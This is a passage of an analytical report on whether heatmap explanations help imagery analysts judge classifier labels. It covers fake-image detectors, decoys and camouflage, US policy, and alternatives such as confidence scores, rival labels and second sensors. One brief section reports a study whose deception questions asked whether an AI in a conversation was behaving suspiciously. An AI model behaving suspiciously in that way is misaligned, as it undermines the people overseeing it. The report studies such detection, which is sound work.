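Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 heatmaps with a random one. Twelve beat it on edited pictures and eight on generated ones. No Grad-CAM variant beat the random map on either kind of picture, and the adapted version of Grad-CAM was significantly worse than random on generated pictures.

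There are two likely reasons. First, the evidence that a picture is synthetic may be a faint statistical pattern across the whole frame, and Grad-CAM is better suited to compact objects. Second, the detector is a transformer, a type of network that divides a picture into patches, whereas Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. The result is a strong reason for caution about using Grad-CAM on a modern fake detector, but not on an older classifier of vehicles.

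The ranking depends on the detector and on the test. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited pictures as real, and no map beat the random one with that version. When the researchers tested the earlier version by replacing regions of the picture with a uniform colour instead of blur, some of their own maps went from better than random to worse than random. They did not repeat that check on the final detector.

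A map that passes the deletion test may still fail to show what the forger changed. Occlusion scored only 0.256 on a measure of overlap with the edited area, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers' best map scored 0.466, and the blob in the centre scored 0.462 because people tend to put things in the middle of a picture. An analyst checking whether someone has added an aircraft to a photograph of an airfield needs to see the altered area, and a faithful map of the detector's evidence might highlight a different area.

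Some evidence that a picture is fake has no location in the picture. An early version of the detector scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this fell to 0.7254 when the researchers saved the fake pictures in the same file format as the real ones. The detector had largely learned to recognise the format. A heatmap cannot mark a file format, so it would still have put its red patch somewhere in the picture. Imagery from different suppliers also differs in processing and compression, so a detector of fake satellite pictures could learn the same shortcut.

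Kuturin and colleagues tested no users, and they state plainly that their results do not show whether a map helps a person decide.

### What people look for in a fake

Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, tested how well heatmaps match the clues that people notice. They showed 100 people 52 generated pictures and asked them to click one or two points that looked artificial and explain why. They turned the clicks into a map for each picture and compared it with the output of 16 heatmap methods on four detectors.

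When a picture included a person, 69.7% of the responses selected that person, most often the face or hands. The heatmaps matched the clicks best in pictures without people. They matched less well in pictures from DALL-E 2, an older generator whose errors are easier to see, which suggests that the detectors don't use the flaws most obvious to a viewer.

The match was also poor for most of the specific reasons that people gave. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best combination of method and detector averaged 0.38 for odd textures and details, 0.29 for errors in perspective and lighting, 0.22 for nonsensical writing and 0.18 for an unnatural background. Two smooth maps partly overlap by chance, so these figures may overstate the agreement, and Poletti and colleagues report no comparison with a random map. An analyst would check perspective, lighting and background in a suspicious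 aerial photograph.

Poletti and colleagues judge an explanation by how closely it matches people's clicks. They acknowledge that this measures how sensible a map looks and not how accurately it describes the detector, but they consider the accuracy of the methods already well established. The results of Kuturin and colleagues, and the sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues, make that hard to accept. Choosing the map that best matches a viewer's expectations may mean choosing the most persuasive one. The survey cannot show whether such a map would be more persuasive, because participants never saw a heatmap or had to tell a fake picture from a real one.

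An older experiment has a similar limitation. In *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021), 84 people compared two heatmaps for each fake picture and chose the one closer to their own idea of why it was fake. One heatmap came from an ordinary detector and the other from a detector that did not use fine patterns invisible to people. The second kind received 71% of the votes. But the votes measured only preference, and the invisible patterns may be the best evidence that a picture is fake. If a detector relies on them, its heatmap will mark areas where the viewer can see nothing wrong, so the viewer has to trust the detector. Excluding the patterns makes the heatmap easier to follow, but the detector may then miss more fakes.

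*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) comes closest to the experiment an agency would want. More than 1,560 people judged whether faces were real or synthetic and marked the regions that supported their judgments. They first worked unaided, then with the detector's decision, a heatmap, or both. The group that saw only the decision is the proper baseline for the group that saw both. The researchers concluded that people with machine support did better than chance, and that the way developers present the support and build trust in it strongly affects the result. Beating chance is a low standard and does not show that the heatmap helped beyond the decision alone.

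Marking a picture may itself help people spot fakes. In *CYBORG* (2021), 363 online workers saw pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, and had to identify one of them and highlight the regions that supported their choice. They were substantially more accurate than people in an earlier experiment by other researchers, who made the same kind of choice without highlighting anything. No detector or machine heatmap was involved. Having to point to evidence may make people look harder, though the two experiments used different participants, which could account for some of the gap.

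### Decoys and camouflage

Altered and fabricated pictures misrepresent the scene, but a decoy can deceive even in a genuine picture. Suppose an army puts an inflatable tank in a field and a satellite photographs it. The classifier labels it "tank" because it has the shape of a tank, and the heatmap marks the turret and gun barrel. The heatmap accurately shows why the classifier chose that label, which makes the wrong label more convincing.

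Better heatmaps cannot solve this problem, for the reason Fok and Weld give. Even a complete account of how the classifier reached its label would list only a tank's turret, barrel and proportions, and the decoy has all of these.

The point can be put in terms of evidence. For an object labelled "tank",

odds of a real tank after seeing the map = odds before × *P*(map | real tank) / *P*(map | decoy)

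Suppose three quarters of the apparent tanks in an area are real, so the odds before seeing a heatmap are 3 to 1 (these numbers are invented). If a map centred on the turret appears for 90% of real tanks and 90% of decoys, the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the analyst has learned nothing from it. Such a map could even be more common for decoys, because a decoy has to be easy to recognise, while real tanks may be muddy, partly hidden or covered with equipment. If it appeared for 80% of real tanks and 95% of decoys, the odds would fall to about 2.5 to 1, and the map would be slight evidence of a decoy.

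Camouflage can make a classifier miss a real weapon. If a net hides a launcher completely, the classifier may report nothing, so there is no label for a heatmap to explain. If a cover makes the launcher look like a civilian lorry, the classifier may label it "truck", with a heatmap that correctly marks the cover. An analyst who checked that the red patch was on the vehicle would see nothing wrong.

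Decoys and camouflage are also easier for an opponent to use than adversarial images. To alter an image, the opponent has to get access to it between the camera and the analyst, and needs some way of making the classifier fail. Putting up an inflatable tank requires neither, and it may deceive the analyst as well as the software.

The experiments by Nguyen and Folke did not include decoys, so we can only infer how a heatmap would affect an analyst looking at one. The most likely harm is that it would draw attention away from signs of the decoy. Those signs may lie around the object. For example, there may be no tracks leading to a vehicle that supposedly drove there. A heatmap of the classifier's evidence for "tank" is unlikely to mark bare ground, and a red patch on the turret would draw the analyst's attention to the most convincing part of the fake.

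## What an intelligence imagery tool should show

An agency that buys an imagery classifier has to decide what analysts see alongside the label. The tool could show a heatmap, a confidence score, similar images, the case for a different label, or an image of the same place from another sensor. It could also hide the label until the analyst has made their own judgment. Official rules leave most of this choice to the agency.

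### What the rules ask for

US policy changed in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It does not mention explainability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It defines robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A tool that showed only labels could meet both definitions if the agency tested it well and analysts could overrule it.

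The memorandum also rescinded the previous policy, NSM-25, and its guidance. It gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue new rules for AI in national security systems and 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods. It ordered a classified annex too, so the public rules may be incomplete.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has a more detailed directive. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings when appropriate, and holds them responsible for the resulting analysis. Agencies must audit their AI, keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance, and normally tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. The directive does not require an explanation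 with each output.

ICD 505 builds on NSM-25, so parts of it now refer to rescinded rules. The White House has told agency heads to bring their policies into line. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was already developing a new framework and standards.

Analysts can exercise their right to challenge a label by examining the picture, comparing it with earlier ones or asking a colleague, even if the tool does not explain the label. A heatmap helps them exercise that right only if it makes wrong labels easier to recognise, and most of the experiments on single images found that it did not.

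The older principles, which the intelligence agencies published in 2020, put more weight on explanation. An official said at the time that AI must produce results "that policy makers can interpret and use their human judgement to act on". Defense One's *New Intelligence-Community AI Principles Seek to Make Tools Useful — and Law-Abiding* (2020) took this to mean that anyone should be able to understand how the program reached its conclusion. These are separate demands, since a minister can interpret "two launchers, moderate confidence" without knowing anything about the classifier. ICD 505 still directs agencies to follow the Intelligence Community's principles of AI ethics or their successors.

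The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles include traceability, which means that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists explainability and traceability among its principles of responsible use. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. Training and good documentation could satisfy all three policies at least as well as a heatmap. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which NSPM-11 ordered the department to update, aims to reduce failures in autonomous weapons, so it has little bearing on an analyst's display.

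### What is known about tools in use

Little is public about what analysts see on their screens. Pierson describes what Maven detects but not how it displays the results. In its request for new tools, NGA asks for confidence metrics. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that analysts see labels and scores, but not that they see heatmaps.

Pierson writes that agencies expect AI to be accurate, explainable and robust to manipulation, a higher standard than they apply to human analysts. *Human-On-The-Loop* (Arthur, Ayers and colleagues, 2020), written mainly by NGA staff, warns that trust in a system will decline if it cannot convey why it identified an object at a given level of uncertainty. That is probably true, but it is a weak argument for heatmaps. Trust should decline if the classifier is often wrong, and in several experiments heatmaps raised people's trust without improving their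 decisions.

Developers are already applying heatmaps to military targets. *Towards Explainable Visual Vessel Recognition Using Fine-Grained Classification and Image Retrieval* (Karus, Schwenker and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier for warships and other military vessels. Two of the researchers work for Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors. The team collected 15,858 photographs of 137 vessel classes from a website for ship enthusiasts. Their best classifier correctly labelled 99.7% of the test pictures, but only 65.8% of those in a less tidy set of 20 classes from a commercial naval database.

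Two of the 137 classes, Hameln and Kulmbach, differ only in the radar on top of the ship, which is spherical on the Kulmbach. A heatmap should suit this case well, because the distinguishing feature is in one place. On a correctly labelled Kulmbach, the methods that hide parts of the picture marked the radar, while Grad-CAM marked the whole ship and some of the background. Grad-CAM also did poorly on the deletion test, where lower scores are better. It scored 0.142, while the best method, RISE, scored 0.035. RISE hides thousands of random combinations of regions and averages the effect on the classifier's score.

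The researchers calculated those scores only for pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. They also show a picture in which the classifier mistook a Kulmbach for a Hameln. The heatmap for "Hameln" marked a diagonal line on the hull, which mattered for both labels, and showed little weight on the radar. The heatmap for "Kulmbach" marked the radar as well. An analyst who saw only the "Hameln" map would have seen a red patch on a ship and might have accepted the label. Seeing both maps could have prompted the analyst to check the radar.

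Karus and colleagues did not test whether people would notice this. They hoped that heatmaps would increase acceptance of the technology, but greater acceptance does harm when the label is wrong. Their photographs show ships only from the side, so the results do not carry over to satellite imagery. Every test picture showed a known type of vessel, and the classifier could not answer "none of these", which is the right answer for a decoy or a new type of ship.

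### Testers and analysts need different things

Heatmaps have worked best for finding faulty classifiers, which is a tester's job. A tester has hundreds of pictures with known answers and can look for a pattern across many maps. If the maps suggest that a classifier recognises the Kulmbach by a line on its hull, the tester can paint out the line in 50 pictures, do the same separately with the radar, and see which change alters the labels. If the suspicion is wrong, the tester loses an afternoon. An analyst with one image can't run that check, and a mistake may end up in a report.

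Heatmaps revealed only some kinds of fault in the experiments described earlier, so testers should never pass a classifier just because its heatmaps show no faults. They should use heatmaps to identify possible faults, then check for those faults with altered images.

Heatmaps are also useful for audits after a failure. If an analyst reports a launcher that turns out to be a lorry, investigators will want to know whether the classifier had a general fault or the picture was unusual. Heatmaps may help them decide what to test next. The analyst never needs to see these heatmaps, because the software can compute them afterwards if the agency has kept the image and the exact version of the classifier.

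In a report, however, analysts must follow the agencies' standards for analysis and sourcing, and ODNI requires that AI let them do so. A separate ODNI standard sets out how to cite public and commercial data, including services powered by AI, according to Federal News Network. An analyst can meet such requirements by recording the classifier that produced the label, its score, and the other evidence for the conclusion. A heatmap would show which parts of the image influenced the label, but, as Fok and Weld argue, it cannot verify that the object is a launcher. It might also impress the report's readers, who usually know less about imagery than the analyst.

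Arthur and colleagues ask who would be to blame if a ship were lost because an automatically updated sea chart contained an unknown bias or "was actively deceived". The US rules assign responsibility to people, so an explanation that makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate leaves them responsible for more mistakes.

### A break-even rule

Analysts may still benefit from an explanation if it leads them to accept enough right labels to outweigh the extra wrong ones. Suppose it raises the acceptance rate for right labels by Δ*a* and the rate for wrong labels by Δ*w*. Each additional right label accepted brings a benefit *B*, and each additional wrong one has a cost *C*. If a share *e* of all labels is wrong, the average gain per label is

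(1 − *e*) × Δ*a* × *B* − *e* × Δ*w* × *C*

This is positive only when

*e* < Δ*a* × *B* / (Δ*a* × *B* + Δ*w* × *C*)

If an explanation raises the acceptance rates for correct and wrong labels equally, and accepting a wrong label does five times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the explanation helps overall only when fewer than 1/(1 + 5), or one in six, of the labels are wrong. Above that share, it does net harm.

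The next table uses invented inputs and assumes that both acceptance rates rise by five percentage points. Its figures are the net gain per 100 labels, in multiples of *B*.

| Share of labels wrong | Wrong acceptance costs 5*B* | Wrong acceptance costs 20*B* |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +4.40 | +2.90 |
| 5% | +3.50 | −0.25 |
| 10% | +2.00 | −5.50 |
| 25% | −2.50 | −21.25 |

Altered images and decoys add wrong labels, and these are likely to be harmful because the opponent chooses which objects the analysts misjudge. Deception therefore moves an agency down and to the right in the table. When the harm from a wrong acceptance is 20*B*, the limit falls from one in six to one in 21.

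A small number of planted errors can cancel the benefit of an explanation. For the classifier in the second row, whose ordinary mistakes make up 5% of its labels and carry a loss of 5*B* each, the explanation gains 3.5*B* per 100 labels. If accepting a planted error carries a loss of 100*B*, and the explanation raises acceptance of planted errors by ten percentage points, about as much as similar examples did for the altered dog pictures of Nguyen and colleagues, then each planted error adds an expected loss of 10*B*. One planted error in roughly every 290 labels would then cancel the whole benefit.

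The rule can also change the conclusion drawn from a published experiment. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. The fullest display improved overall accuracy, but it raised acceptance of right and wrong verdicts about equally. If accepting a wrong verdict were five times as harmful as accepting a right one was helpful, the display would have done more harm than good.

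Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong labels equally. If accepting a wrong label does harm equal to 5*B*, and confidence scores are accurate, then by the rule the explanation helps only with individual labels that score above about 0.83, but analysts have most reason to want one when the score is low. An instruction to accept labels above 0.83 would bring the same kind of benefit without a heatmap. An explanation is therefore worth adding only if it raises acceptance of right labels more than acceptance of wrong ones.

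Some explanations make people more doubtful, as heatmaps did in the experiment by Yang, Vong and colleagues. Both changes are then negative and the inequality reverses, so the explanation helps only when the share of wrong labels is above the limit. An agency might want such an explanation for pictures from an unfamiliar supplier but not for those from its own satellites.

The rule leaves out the analyst's time. Heatmaps slowed the mine hunters without improving their decisions, so if the rule counted time, the result for them would have been negative whatever *B* and *C* were. The rule also needs Δ*a* and Δ*w* measured on the agency's own analysts, and the rate at which opponents plant errors, which the agency can only guess.

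### Confidence scores and plain evidence

A confidence score is the simplest alternative, but the 2023 experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggests that scores can mislead people when they poorly match the AI's accuracy. An agency should check the scores against known answers before displaying them, and repeat the check for each sensor and region. Even accurate scores offer little protection against errors that an opponent causes deliberately, because the opponent can look for image alterations that produce a wrong classification with a high score.

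A tool can also use confidence scores to choose which cases a person sees. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 AI-written sentences that people and an AI judged as accurate or inaccurate. The AI alone judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the majority vote of several people was correct on 80.6%. When people decided only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and the AI decided the rest, the combined accuracy was 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

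When the researchers then showed people the AI's label, explanation and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

For imagery, the equivalent might be earlier pictures of the site and reference photographs of likely vehicles, with no label. This is an extrapolation from text. The benefit also may not last, because the evidence stopped helping participants as they gained practice, and the more leading displays became harmful. Imagery analysts start with far more practice. Letting the machine handle images it labels confidently, without human review, would also be dangerous if opponents can cause confident mistakes, since no person would see those mistakes.

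### Similar examples and rival labels

Showing people similar images improved their decisions about everyday objects but led them to accept more wrong labels for handwritten digits and dog breeds. The main problem is that ordinary nearest-neighbour examples come only from the class the classifier has chosen, so they show how the label could be right.

Searching for similar ships across all classes avoids this, and Karus and colleagues also trained networks to do it. For a picture of a Kulmbach, the first three ships found were all of the right class, even though the classifier had called a Kulmbach a Hameln. Disagreement between the two systems would be a useful warning, but one example is little evidence of how often the search would catch the classifier's mistakes. The search was less accurate than the classifier on the harder set of pictures (55.4% against 65.8%), but it is easier to extend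 to new classes.

A tool could instead show the two most likely labels with an explanation for each. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with text questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident and showed people its two best answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

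Most of the improvement came on questions where the AI's first answer was right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those (*p* = 0.006) and by 5.3 on the others (*p* = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but the effect was milder than that, since people did not become less accurate when the AI's first answer was wrong. They gained little on those questions, partly because they tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. An imagery tool could show the two labels in random order and without scores, so that neither appeared to be the one the AI preferred.

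Rival labels can draw attention to the feature that separates two classes, as the two Kulmbach heatmaps might have done. They work less well if none of them is correct. For example, asking "T-72 or T-90?" is useful if the object is a real tank, but may stop an analyst from considering that it is a decoy. The tool should therefore always offer "neither" as an answer.

### Judging first and asking for explanations

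People can also form their own view before seeing the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at meals and chose ingredients to replace, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

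The three procedures significantly reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary explanations, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an agency that lets its analysts vote on a design may end up with the least protective one. The participants were lay people and the task did not involve identifying vehicles, so the size of the effect could be quite different for analysts.

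Having analysts judge first also conflicts with the main reason for buying a classifier, which is that they don't have time to look at everything. One compromise is for the tool to mark a spot on the image and show its label and score only after the analyst has said what is there. Analysts would still miss whatever the tool failed to mark, but its label wouldn't influence their first judgement of a marked object.

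Answering before they see the label would also keep analysts in practice. Arthur and colleagues warn that analysts who process less imagery become less sensitive to signs that are hard to detect. Managers could also compare the first answers with the final ones to see how often each analyst abandons a correct judgement after seeing a wrong label, which is the strict definition of overreliance.

An agency that keeps heatmaps could show them only on request. Analysts who didn't want one would lose no time, and a heatmap would not automatically reinforce every wrong label. But analysts would tend to request one when they were unsure, and a plausible map can be persuasive when the object is unfamiliar. The tool could reduce this risk by asking for the analyst's own judgement before showing the map, and by also showing a map for the rival label.

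### Splitting the task

Another approach is to divide a judgement into smaller questions and ask people only the ones the machine is unsure about. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine parts. People answered roughly a fifth of the parts, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The table shows how this changed accuracy on the questions where the AI had been least confident.

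| Type of question | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Long reading passages | +25 |
| Very difficult expert questions | +18 |
| Searching for facts | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three sets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 |

Each type had at most a few dozen questions, so the figures for individual types are rough. Splitting tasks also made almost no difference across the full test of 952 questions. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the best combination with split tasks was right 69.2% of the time. People could not have added much, because they were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

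The failure on deception is the most relevant result for imagery. Some of these questions were about whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model split up the subject matter, such as gardening advice, but never included the question of whether anything was suspicious. Confidence scores also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the deception questions.

A tool that asked "How many wheels?", "How long is it?" and "Is there a launch tube?" would repeat this mistake, since a good decoy would satisfy all three. Someone has to ask whether the vehicle could be a fake, whether tracks lead to it and whether it has moved since last week. The agency should write these questions itself and put them to a person every time, however high the machine's confidence score. The participants in this experiment were lay people, and analysts trained to look for deception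 might do better with the same questions.

### A second sensor

Heatmaps, examples and split questions all rework the original picture. A radar or infrared image of the same place can add evidence that the picture does not contain. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that shows why this matters, although the model concerns advice from an AI and the paper does not discuss sensors.

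In the model, a person combines their own evidence with the machine's to choose between two answers. The strength of the person's evidence is *τ*ₕ and that of the machine's is *τ*ₘ. The overlap *λ* is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has, and *β* is the weight the person gives the machine. If the person treats the two bodies of evidence as independent, then

accuracy = Φ( (*τ*ₕ + *β* × *τ*ₘ) / √(2 × (*τ*ₕ + *β*² × *τ*ₘ + 2 × *β* × *λ* × *τ*ₘ)) )

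where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. Take *τ*ₕ = 2 and *τ*ₘ = 1 (invented values), so that the person alone is right 84% of the time. With *β* = 1 and entirely new evidence (*λ* = 0), accuracy rises to 89%. If the machine's evidence is all familiar (*λ* = 1), accuracy falls to 83%, because the person counts the same evidence twice.

A heatmap probably overlaps heavily with what the analyst already sees in the picture. If it highlights a visible turret in red, the analyst may treat the highlight as a second reason to believe the object is a tank. A radar image should overlap less with what the analyst sees in the picture.

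The model's assumption about double counting still needs better evidence. Kong and colleagues applied the model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, but got only a weak estimate of how much these people allowed for the overlap. The participants gave the AI about a quarter of the ideal weight. At that weight, the invented example gives 84% with complete overlap and 87% with none, so double counting does almost no harm, but new evidence still helps.

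The gain can be larger with decoys. Suppose again that three quarters of the apparent tanks in an area are real, and that infrared images show a warm engine in 60% of the real ones but only 10% of the decoys. A warm engine then raises the odds of a real tank from 3:1 to 18:1. A heatmap centred on the turret left the odds at 3:1 because it was equally common for tanks and decoys. These numbers are invented too, and the opponent can change them. If the opponent puts heaters in half of the decoys, a warm engine raises the odds only to 3.6:1.

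Pierson writes that when analysts use a classifier to identify targets, its output has to hold up across different sensors, conditions and times. Checking this with another image is difficult because a second satellite may not pass for hours, and by then the vehicle may have moved. An agency could reserve the extra collection for labels that would lead to serious action if accepted, where the cost *C* in the break-even rule is highest. Whoever reads the second image should do so before learning how the classifier labeled the first, or they may only look for signs that the label was right.
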